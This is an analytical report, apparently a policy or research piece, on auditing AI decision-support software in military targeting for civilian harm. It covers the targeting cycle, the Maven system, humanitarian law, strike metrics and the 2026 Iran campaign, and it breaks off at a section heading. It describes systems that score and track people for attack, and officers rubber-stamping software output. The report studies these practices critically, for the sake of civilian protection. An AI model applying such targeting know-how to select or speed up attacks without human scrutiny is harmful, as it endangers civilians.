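# Auditing AI Decision Support in Military Targeting for Its Effects on Civilians

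## How targets are chosen and where AI gives advice

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to help them decide what to attack. The software sorts through drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and written reports, then advises, for example, that a building resembles an ammunition store, that a man moves like the members of a known armed group, or that a particular aircraft could reach the target soonest. A person then decides whether to attack. Israel has reportedly used such software in Gaza, as have forces in the Russia–Ukraine war, and the United States used it in its 2026 war with Iran. Researchers disagree about how these systems affect civilians. Some expect quicker and fuller analysis to keep attacks away from civilians, while others expect commanders to rely too heavily on opaque and biased outputs. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 study from the International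 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out both views. An audit of such a system looks for evidence of how acting on its advice affects civilians.

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse data and advise people on military decisions, here on whom or what to attack, while a person makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that computers have advised officers since the 1970s, but the older programs followed rules that people had written. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and anyone can check it. Newer systems derive their rules from data. Such a system labels an object a missile because it closely resembles the examples labelled "missile" in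 its training data, so the output is a degree of resemblance, often shown as a percentage.

The word "support" can mislead by implying that the software strengthens the judgement of the people it advises. Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the term because it is common in the debate, but they do not make that assumption.

### One target, followed through the cycle

Officers plan attacks in a repeating sequence called the targeting cycle. It starts with a commander's aims, continues through finding, checking and approving targets, and ends with the attack and the assessment afterwards. Doctrines divide the cycle differently. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has six phases, while Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several doctrines into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International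 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). This section illustrates the six phases with an invented target, a one-storey warehouse in a contested town, eighteen metres from a working clinic. Analysts suspect that the warehouse holds rockets.

The targeting cycle begins with the commander's aims. In this example, the commander wants to end rocket fire on a supply road within ten days, and the warehouse is not yet under consideration. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* treats a target as important only for what it enables the enemy to do, so the warehouse will be worth attacking only if its contents support the rocket fire on that road. AI plays little part at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun regard its use for setting aims as more an aspiration than a practice, though wargaming software may shape the aims indirectly.

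Software can do much of its work in phase two, target development and prioritisation. A computer-vision model, which recognises objects in images, draws boxes around lorries and long crates in drone footage of the warehouse yard. Another program merges the footage with satellite pictures, phone intercepts and a map, so an analyst can see that a member of a rocket crew made a call from the yard while a lorry was unloading. A scoring model compares the site with stores the force has previously confirmed and ranks it fourth among sixty candidates. Software can score people in the same way, by checking how closely their daily movements and contacts resemble those of suspected fighters. Press reports describe Lavender, an Israeli system, as doing this in Gaza. Finally, a language model condenses forty informants' reports into a paragraph.

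The product is a target nomination, a proposal to attack the warehouse, which can come from an analyst or from the software. Wood and colleagues treat nomination separately from intelligence processing because the two raise different difficulties. A box around a crate shows the analyst where to look, whereas a nomination includes a conclusion about what the building is, and people later in the process may never open the footage behind it. People still have to vet the nomination. Intelligence staff check the evidence, and military lawyers advise on the law and the force's own rules of engagement.

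In phase three, capabilities analysis, planners match a weapon to the target. A heavy bomb would certainly destroy the rockets and would probably bring down the clinic's near wall. A smaller bomb, with a fuse that delays the explosion until it is inside, might spare the wall but leave some rockets intact. Software can propose which weapon to use; Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that advertised a chatbot for picking munitions, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the laws of war. The planners also prepare a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of the civilian harm the attack will cause. For the warehouse, the estimate might be nine civilian deaths with the heavy bomb at noon and one with the smaller bomb at three in the morning. Some commentators hope that AI will improve these forecasts by mapping infrastructure. Here, such a map could show that the clinic draws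 its electricity through the warehouse.

The commander then approves the attack, refuses it or sends it back for more evidence. After approving an attack, the commander assigns forces to it. Software may rank the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike.

Mission planning and execution follow. A crew prepares the flight, sensor operators keep watching the site, and software tracks vehicles or counts people in the yard. The software may also send alerts when something changes. An Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. At the warehouse, an alert that patients have started to queue along the shared wall would be more useful, because the crew can still break off the attack.

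The last phase is assessment, in which software can compare images from before and after the attack to estimate the damage. Blanchard and Bruun describe this phase as assessing how effective the attack was. By that measure, destroying a warehouse counts as a success even if the attack also leaves a nearby clinic unable to treat patients.

In actual operations, phases overlap, run backwards and sometimes happen at once. The warehouse was an example of deliberate targeting, in which staff have time to put a target into a plan. If the drone showed men loading rockets onto a lorry, the commander could switch to dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear too late for the plan. Staff would then have to finish the same checks before the lorry left. Buildings can also need quick decisions, and U.S. Air Force doctrine cautions against equating dynamic targeting with moving targets.

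### Maven Smart System

The United States already runs much of this sequence on one platform, Maven Smart System, which the government owns and the data company Palantir develops, as Terrill (2026) explains in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 by applying AI to drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description. In 2024 the version that US forces in the Middle East used drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search live video and satellite feeds, and a yellow box appears on the user's screen around each possible target. The user can select a box, compare the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Language-model tools answer questions in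 ordinary English, suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using Maven, about twice as many as in January, according to a Pentagon official whom Harper (2026) quotes in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

Outsiders cannot tell which AI model contributed to which attack. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language tools. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a court that xAI's Grok also runs inside Maven, where its uses include targeting. He credited Grok with helping to deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war, but did not explain how operators had used it. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) shows that Stanley was supporting the government's attempt to end a lawsuit against a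 power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, which gave him a reason to stress Grok's importance.

The figures that officials publish measure volume. Stanley told a conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, which is one every four minutes. This rate can't be used to work out how long anyone spent on a decision, since many teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before the war. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven and about 20 people matched the performance of the best-known US targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it cites evidence about output and gives no rate of mistaken targets or count of civilian deaths.

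### Advice and autonomous weapons

Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun find two main differences between autonomous weapons and decision support. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase, whereas advisory software can be used in almost any phase. The two also differ in how mistakes lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes the clinic's ambulance for a rocket carrier will attack it unless something stops the weapon, but if advisory software makes the same mistake, a person has to believe it and act on it before anyone dies. Safeguards for advisory software therefore depend on whether its users can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

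Some equipment fits both descriptions. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from this that a system's category depends on how a force sets it up and commands it, as well as on how engineers built it.

Speed blurs the line further. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of Project Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, in which an officer describes quickly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If the warehouse reaches an officer as a single line on a screen, with a rank, a recommended bomb, an estimate of one death and a button, the software has combined the work of several specialists, and the officer can only choose whether to trust the result. The ICRC calls the danger a human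 "rubber stamp". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, makes the danger worse, especially when the advice matches what the officer already expected.

How much the human still decides at that point is disputed. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from Israel's reported practice that such systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. An officer who presses a button after five seconds still differs from a Patriot in automatic mode, because the officer can refuse. Auditors can check whether officers ever refuse, and whether they refuse the right proposals.

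### The law on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, including the protection of civilians. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its core rules also bind states as customary law.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. A warehouse is ordinarily a civilian object, but it becomes a military objective if its use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. A warehouse holding rockets for the supply road would qualify, but an empty one that looks like a rocket store would not. The clinic next door has special protection as a medical facility, which it keeps even if the warehouse holds rockets.

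Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to protect civilians even when the target is lawful. Those who plan an attack must take constant care, do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. In the warehouse example, this is a reason to use the small bomb at three in the morning. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm will be excessive. If circumstances permit, they must also give warning of attacks that may affect civilians.

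"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian as well as military, so not every imaginable precaution is required. Watching the warehouse for another hour is feasible if a drone is free and no launch is imminent, but it may not be if the lorry is already moving. Feasibility is harder to judge when the attacker is the one in a hurry. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a force which deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot then use lack of time as an excuse. Commanders tend to see the pace as something the enemy imposes, and an American general told Manson much the same about automation. Human Rights Watch's argument matters for AI because staff can use an hour saved by software either for verification or for the next target. The ICRC points out that militaries themselves recognise slowing down, or "tactical patience",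 as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. Even with an estimate of one death, somebody has to judge how much military advantage destroying the rockets would bring, and how losing electricity would affect the clinic's patients, to decide whether the strike on the warehouse is proportionate. In the ICRC's view, only people can decide this. They may use software to inform their decision, but relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess the information available from all sources.

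Because the rule uses the words "expected" and "anticipates", lawyers judge an attack on the information reasonably available at the time to the people who decided on it. A US tribunal at Nuremberg applied this reasoning in 1948 when it acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had honestly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him, although they were not. If the bomb on the warehouse also kills a family sheltering in a cellar that no reasonable check would have revealed, the attack may still have been lawful. An attack can also be unlawful even if it hurts no one, if nobody bothered to verify the target.

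A death count alone therefore cannot establish a violation, and the software could be unsafe for civilians even if every strike were found lawful. Merging data also makes it harder to decide what information was "available" to a commander. Suppose one of Maven's feeds recorded the people in the cellar, but the screen never displayed them. The force would have held the information without the commander knowing it. Treating that as an innocent mistake would reward the force for designing the system badly.

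### Audit, test, legal review and investigation

In an audit, someone with the power to obtain evidence and report failures examines a system against stated criteria and documents the result. The criteria have to be set beforehand, or the auditor can pick ones the system already meets. An auditor would look at more cases than the warehouse. They might draw two hundred nominations of suspected weapons stores, including ones that officers rejected, and find out how many of the buildings held weapons, what the casualty estimates were, how long reviewers spent on each nomination and what happened to the people nearby.

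Testing and evaluation has a narrower purpose, which is to check whether a system meets its requirements. Engineers run trials both before and after the system enters use. They might show the vision model a thousand images of warehouses whose contents they know and count the correct answers. If the requirements cover only detection and speed, a system can pass without anyone checking how it handles clinics. Trials of the model alone also cannot show that tired officers approve its proposals in five seconds. Human Rights Watch adds that simulations and formal methods can assess AI systems only in part, and the ICRC warns of kinds of error that no one can anticipate in testing. An auditor will want to compare the test results with what happened in the field.

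Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. How far this duty extends to advisory software is contested. Government lawyers assess whether the law would prohibit the system's use in some or all circumstances, often before anyone has used it in combat. This general review is separate from a lawyer's advice on a particular target, such as the warehouse that night.

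Investigators start from an event, such as the US bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, and establish what happened and who, if anyone, should be held responsible. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the Minab bombing killed at least 157 people. Investigators may rightly clear a commander who relied on a nomination that looked reasonable, while the software keeps producing the same error elsewhere. An auditor can start before anyone has died and does not need to determine who is at fault. The auditor refers any sampled strike that looks unlawful to the investigators, and their files on past strikes give the auditor evidence that tests on stored images cannot provide.

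## Choosing what to measure: military efficiency or harm to civilians

An auditor has to decide what counts as a good result before looking at any results. Armed forces mostly judge targeting software by military efficiency, meaning output for time and effort: targets processed per day, minutes from detection to strike, staff needed per target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, was describing efficiency when he said that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days (quoted in Newcastle University, 2026). Humanitarian outcomes are what happens to civilians: deaths, injuries, destroyed homes and services, and the later effects of that damage.

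Military efficiency and civilian protection sometimes improve together. Software that finds a clinic beside a targeted warehouse in seconds saves an analyst time and may prevent patients from being killed. But the two can conflict. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired US general Houston Cantwell recalls flying over an Afghan town in 2010 when gunmen in its buildings opened fire on an American convoy. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because they expected the bombs to destroy the neighbouring houses too. A gunship with more suitable weapons dealt with the gunmen fifteen minutes later. An audit that measured response time would count the pilots' decision to hold back as a delay.

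The choice of measure also shapes what engineers build. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) warn that developers may optimise systems for technical performance instead of compliance with the law. For example, a supplier rewarded for the number of targets its system generates per hour has little reason to spend money on helping the system identify clinics.

### Harm per strike and total harm

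Much of the dispute about AI and civilians comes down to one identity:

total civilian harm = number of strikes × average harm per strike

Total civilian deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilian deaths per strike. Separating these two factors is useful because AI can push them in opposite directions. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a day, which kill 0.5 civilians each on average, or 50 people a day. It then adopts software that detects civilians more reliably and proposes targets much faster. The force now carries out 1,000 strikes a day at 0.2 deaths each, and kills 200 people a day. Harm per strike has fallen by 60 per cent, but total deaths have quadrupled.

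If strikes increased tenfold, harm per strike would have to fall by 90 per cent, to 0.05, to keep total harm the same. In general, when strikes increase by a factor of *k*, total harm falls only if harm per strike drops below 1/*k* of its old level.

Now suppose that the force has a fixed list of 1,000 targets and will stop when it has struck them all. At the old pace, this takes ten days and kills 500 civilians. With the software, it takes one day and kills 200. The daily tolls are the same as before, 50 and 200, but 300 fewer civilians die with the software because the bombing ends sooner. A campaign that kills four times as many civilians a day must finish in less than a quarter of the time to kill fewer overall. In this example, that is less than two and a half days.

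Speed alone does less to reduce civilian harm. If the software leaves harm per strike at 0.5, the strikes kill 500 people whether they take ten days or one. A faster campaign can still reduce total harm if the war is also killing civilians in other ways, such as through enemy rockets or hospitals without power. With 20 such deaths a day, total deaths are 700 in the ten-day campaign and 520 in the one-day campaign. But haste can easily erase that gain. If it raises harm per strike to 0.68, total deaths in the one-day campaign also reach 700.

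Much therefore depends on whether the target list is fixed, and in Gaza it was not. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) summarises Israeli reporting that, before October 2023, 100 to 200 strikes a day would leave the Israeli air force with no targets of military value. An AI system called the Gospel then removed this limit on the bombing by helping the air force to keep finding targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a Washington Post investigation which found that Israel used AI to keep up the pace of strikes after it had exhausted a list compiled over years.

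Software cannot extend a target list indefinitely, because its length depends on what the enemy has and on what commanders will accept as a target. By July 2026 Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). An auditor can check whether a list grew by counting nominations before and after the force adopts the software, and whether commanders accepted new kinds of target by counting how many of the added nominations belong to categories the force did not previously target.

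### The pace of the 2026 Iran campaign

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That was reportedly ten times as many as its staff could process before Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Stanley's sworn statement for the Pentagon covers 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and the American total reached 13,000 after 38 days. Israel counted about 4,000 targets over 38 days, according to The Jerusalem Post. The combined total is about 17,000, or nearly 450 a day.

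The campaign began faster than any other recent American or Israeli air campaign. Airwars, which records civilian harm in wars, estimated that the American and Israeli militaries hit about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours. At its average pace in the opening weeks in Gaza, Israel would have hit fewer than half as many in four days. The US-led coalition against Islamic State took more than six months to hit that many.

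The pace alone doesn't measure harm, so the table below sets targets beside civilian deaths. Airwars supplies both figures for the three earlier campaigns. For 2026, two human-rights groups give different counts of civilian deaths. Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026) reports at least 1,030, and HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* reports at least 1,701.

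| Campaign | Declared targets | Days | Civilians killed (minimum) | Deaths per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Lebanon, first day of the September 2024 escalation | 1,600 | 1 | 271 | 0.17 |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | 1,000 | 52 | 258 | 0.26 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 | 12 | 200 | 0.22 |
| United States and Israel in Iran, February–April 2026 | 17,000 | 38 | 1,030 to 1,701 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

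The two Iran campaigns resemble the first worked example. Between June 2025 and 2026, deaths per target (last column) fell by more than half, while total deaths (the column before it) rose five- to eightfold. A reader could cite the fall as evidence that AI spares civilians or the rise as evidence that it endangers them, but could not attribute either change to AI.

None of the earlier campaigns is a baseline without AI, because the United States had used Maven in targeting since at least 2019 and Israel had used the Gospel since the start of the Gaza war. It is also unclear what counts as one target. One Israeli "target" can be an entire base, and Israel's 4,000 targets in 2026 comprised 6,700 components, which it hit in 10,800 attacks with 18,000 bombs. If the United States counted each building on a base as a separate target, deaths per target would fall even though the number of deaths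 stayed the same.

The targets also differed. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a White House count of American targets that included 1,500 air-defence targets. US forces damaged or sank 155 vessels, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026), and a warship at sea has no civilian buildings near it. Airwars lists population density, rules of engagement and the quality of intelligence among the other influences on harm. Policy was changing too. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon had cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians. If harm rose in some part of the war, those cuts could explain the rise as well as the software could.

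AI's contribution to the pace is also uncertain. There were 1,000 targets on the first day, about 1,000 over the next three days combined and, according to a CSIS calculation cited by The Independent, an average of 273 a day in the last two weeks before the April ceasefire. Aircraft, crews, munitions and the supply of remaining targets all limit how much a force can bomb, so the pace could fall even though the software had not become slower.

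Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear how, and how much, US forces were using AI tools in Iran. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes, but "supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target or only displayed the map. If Maven did support nearly every strike, there are also hardly any strikes without it to compare them with. To find out what AI changed, an auditor would need to know which attacks the force would have made without it, and what the results would have been.

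### How AI might spare civilians

The best argument for AI is that many civilians die through mistakes that better information could have prevented. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, and Andrew Ilachinski make this argument in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). They propose software that warns a crew when civilians have moved into the target area, when operators may have confused one vehicle with another, or when a building carries a protected symbol such as a red cross. Such tools lower harm per strike without necessarily raising the number of strikes.

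Such a warning can save lives only if the force has the tool, the tool has current data, and someone acts on the warning. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". He also said that, in his experience, civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error.

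Palantir has demonstrated one such tool, which searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. It always checks the No Strike List, a global register of certain civilian sites. Users can add other sources, such as phone locations or photographs from aid groups, and they choose how wide the circle is and how often to run the check. The clinic is eighteen metres from the warehouse, so even a narrow search would cover it. But if the clinic opened last month and the list is a year old, the search may miss it. An auditor should therefore examine real operations rather than a trade fair demonstration, and look at the settings, the age of the data, and how often a warning led someone to change or cancel a strike.

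Better information can also lead to more strikes. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 planners could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria, because some attacks required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. The magazine suggests that AI could provide that assurance and overcome the delays. This would make each strike safer, but it would also let commanders approve strikes they would otherwise refuse, and some of those would kill people. Deptula doubts the tools would be useful in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day.

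Better identification does not help people whose deaths the commander already expects and accepts. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that greater accuracy alone will not reduce civilian harm, because military doctrine and the number of deaths that commanders tolerate also drive it. It cites a New York Times finding that Israel raised the number of civilian deaths it tolerated per strike in Gaza from 10 to 20, and in some cases allowed more than 100. Accuracy still matters, since a force that mistakes fewer civilians for fighters will kill fewer of them if everything else stays the same, but in Gaza the tolerated number of deaths rose.

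#### Locating aid workers

Some also hope that AI could help keep attacks away from aid workers. Aid organisations often report their locations by email. In Syria, a UN office has passed these reports to the warring parties without checking or changing them, so errors get through and give the parties a reason to distrust the whole list. Some researchers propose that aid organisations send their locations directly to military surveillance software. The software could compare a reported hospital with satellite images, public photographs and phone signals, then confirm to the hospital that its entry is in use.

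This would help a force that wants to avoid the hospital but lacks reliable information about it. It would not restrain a force that deliberately attacks aid workers, and would give that force a more accurate map. Aid organisations also have reason to fear that their data will leak, or that supplying it will make them look like partners of one side. The Arab Reform Initiative cites multiple reports that Israeli forces killed Red Cross medics and journalists whose vehicles or clothing were clearly marked, and concludes that recognising an emblem solves only a small part of the problem. Still, this is among the easiest hopes for AI to check, because an auditor can count how many reported sites appeared on operators' screens, and how many the force hit before and after the connection.

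#### Shorter wars

The most ambitious claim is that faster targeting wins wars sooner and so spares the civilians who would have died in the remaining weeks. Cantwell made a version of this argument to Air & Space Forces Magazine, saying that the aim is to kill the enemy first and that this should reduce civilian casualties overall. Deptula adds that restraint also causes deaths. He says restrictive rules once led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. The question is reasonable, but nobody can answer it because nobody knows how the war would have gone without him.

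The war in Iran gives little support to the claim that AI shortens wars. The opening campaign ended in a ceasefire after 40 days, but the war continued. AlaaElDin and Singh (2026), in *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll*, report that US strikes on one night in September killed 18 people, according to Iran's health minister, and that the Iranian Red Crescent counted four dead at a wedding. In late November, nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war can't refute the general claim, since this one might have lasted longer without AI, but it shows that a force can strike 13,000 targets in 38 days without ending the war. An auditor should therefore credit software with shortening a war only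 after the war is over, and only if there is a reason to think the software shortened it.

So far, the case for AI rests more on what the tools could do than on measured reductions in harm. Assaad and Dorsey accept that properly constrained AI could improve humanitarian outcomes, but find the claims hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia.

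### Lawful attacks that kill civilians

A military lawyer may object that outcomes are the wrong test altogether. The law permits some attacks that are expected to kill civilians, and it judges commanders on what they could reasonably know at the time. A force whose enemy hides rockets beside clinics will kill more civilians than one fighting in a desert, even if it takes more care. Judging that force's software by the death toll would mean blaming the software for the enemy's conduct and for bad luck.

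The objection is right about guilt, because a commander who could not have known about the family in the cellar may have done nothing wrong. But the auditor wants to know whether the force should keep using the software, and the family's death is evidence on that question whether or not anyone is to blame. Suppose the software forecast one civilian death in each of two hundred attacks, and the attacks killed three civilians on average. Each attack might have been lawful when the commander approved it, but the force would still have good reason to correct the software. Once the force knew about the error, later commanders could no longer reasonably rely on a forecast of one death, so the outcomes of past attacks would affect what the law expects in future ones.

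Lewis argues to O'Connor on practical grounds that a force that does not assess the effects of operations involving AI cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. A test based only on lawful procedure would miss software that followed every rule and tripled the number of lawful attacks. It is up to commanders and governments to decide whether those extra attacks were worth the deaths, but they cannot decide sensibly without knowing how many people died.

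Part of the objection is right. A single strike proves little, because who is in the street depends so much on chance. The auditor also has to compare outcomes fairly, using similar targets in similarly crowded places. And the death toll cannot be the only criterion, since software that never proposed a target would score perfectly. The auditor can avoid this problem by keeping the military aim fixed. The commander in the example wants to end rocket fire on the supply road within ten days, so the auditor can ask which way of doing that harms the fewest civilians. Sometimes it will be to guard the road and leave the warehouse standing, an option that anyone counting only targets destroyed would overlook.

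### Measures to fix in advance

Just Security found that recent US Senate bills would require tests of military AI but give little guidance on whether success means technical performance, military effectiveness, legal compliance or protection of civilians. An auditor has to decide this in advance and should write down at least the following.

| Measure | What to report | What to settle beforehand |
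|---|---|---|
| Per strike | Average deaths and injuries; share of strikes that harm any civilian; the worst cases | Whether a "strike" is a target, an attack or a bomb |
| Per period | Total deaths, injuries, and destroyed homes and services | Start and end dates, and how long to follow later effects |
| By group harmed | Harm to children, patients, aid workers and displaced people | Who counts as a civilian, and how to treat the unidentified dead |
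| Against a comparison | The difference in each measure above | What the force would otherwise have done to reach the same military aim |

The worst strikes should be recorded separately because an average hides them. O'Connor puts the toll of the Minab school bombing at 156 civilians, and other counts are higher. Even 156 deaths would be between 9 and 15 per cent of the civilian deaths that the two human-rights groups counted. A system could lower the average by sparing one person in each of many small strikes and still make another strike like Minab more likely.

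Totals for a period should include every strike by the force, not only those in which AI played a recorded part. Software that frees ten analysts and four aircraft from one task may lead to attacks elsewhere that don't involve the software. If the force claims that speed saves lives by shortening the war, the auditor should also count civilians who die from enemy fire or for lack of medical care, since a shorter war is supposed to prevent those deaths.

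Counts of civilian and military deaths depend on who classifies the dead. Hengaw counted 7,650 dead in Iran and classed 13.5 per cent of them as civilians. HRANA counted 3,636 dead, classed 1,701 (47 per cent) as civilians and could not classify 714. Instead of guessing how many of those 714 were civilians, an auditor can report a range, from 1,701 civilian deaths if none were to 2,415 if all were. A force that presumes unidentified men to be fighters will report fewer civilian deaths, and can lower the number further by identifying fewer of the dead.

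An audit's verdict can depend on what it compares. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that AI systems used in applying force make errors no more often than trained human operators. That is a sensible minimum, but it limits the rate of error, not the total. If people propose 100 targets and software proposes 1,000, and 2 per cent of each are wrong, the people make two errors and the software makes twenty. The software would pass, even though it would put ten times as many civilians or civilian buildings in danger. Auditors should therefore compare totals as well as rates, preferably with those of similar units that did not have the software, or of the same unit before it arrived.

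Either comparison needs records kept before the audit began. Turse reports that the Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff and scrapped a records database. Without a reliable account of the harm a force caused before it adopted AI, an auditor can still measure the harm the force causes now, but will struggle to tell whether the software increased or reduced that harm.

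## Deciding which systems and decisions the audit covers

After choosing the measures, the auditor needs a list of the software and decisions to apply them to, which the law does not provide. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I and, in the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 require armed forces to examine new technology before using it. But both were written for weapons and may not cover software that only gives advice.

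### Advisory software and the rules on weapons

The legal review under Article 36 covers new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Means include weapons and their associated equipment, and methods are ways of using them. A new missile clearly needs a review, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether decision support does, especially when it is a single critical program inside a larger system. They note that states have yet to address the question systematically.

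The ICRC favours a broad reading. It treats software built into a weapon platform as a means of warfare, and software that influences how forces use their weapons as a method. The program that ranked the warehouse fourth of sixty would then need a review, because the ranking affects which buildings the force bombs. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, records a similar argument by Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law. She would review decision-support systems that are critical to targeting because they substantially affect the means and methods of warfare, even though they are not weapons themselves. Her case is strongest where officers approve almost everything the software proposes. The software then has much the same effect on who dies as a weapon that picks its own targets, so it would be odd to review only the weapon.

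A sceptic can reply that advice harms nobody until a person acts on it, and that the law already binds that person. The broad reading also has no obvious limit, since weather forecasts and paper maps influence how forces use weapons too. And lawyers reviewing an advisory program might find little to object to, because such a program is rarely unlawful in itself when the same ranking can inform either a careful or a careless decision.

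Klonowska's word "critical" excludes most maps and forecasts. The point about lawfulness is harder to answer, and Assaad and Dorsey partly concede it. They think the Israeli systems Lavender and the Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review, because the problem is mainly how the force uses them. Extending Article 36 would therefore subject more software to legal review, but a favourable review would not establish how many civilians the software endangers. An auditor can start before the legal dispute is settled.

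Directive 3000.09 leaves a similar gap. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including remotely operated armed platforms. A model that highlights lorries for the crew of an armed drone might therefore fall under the directive as part of the drone, but the same model might not be covered when an analyst runs it in Maven. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI as such or set specific tests for it. A Pentagon official told the outlet that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. This assigns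 responsibility without establishing who checks the model's advice.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so an auditor must first find out which version is in force. A bill in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would extend such reviews to AI capabilities in general. Trump's memorandum also requires testing of all AI that national security agencies adopt, to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, but none of these is a measure of harm to civilians.

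A more useful boundary includes every component whose output could change whom the force attacks, which weapon it uses, when it strikes or whether it attacks at all. This excludes the force's payroll software. In the warehouse example, it includes the vision model, the program that matched the phone call, the ranking, the summary of informants' reports and the casualty estimate. It also includes the program that ranks available aircraft, because if an aircraft with only heavy bombs is at the top of the list, the strike may destroy a wall of the clinic.

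The audit should also cover ordinary databases. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan notes that outdated intelligence, not AI, was probably responsible for the bombing of the school in Minab. An auditor who examined only the AI models might have found nothing wrong.

### Where a civilian can enter the target list

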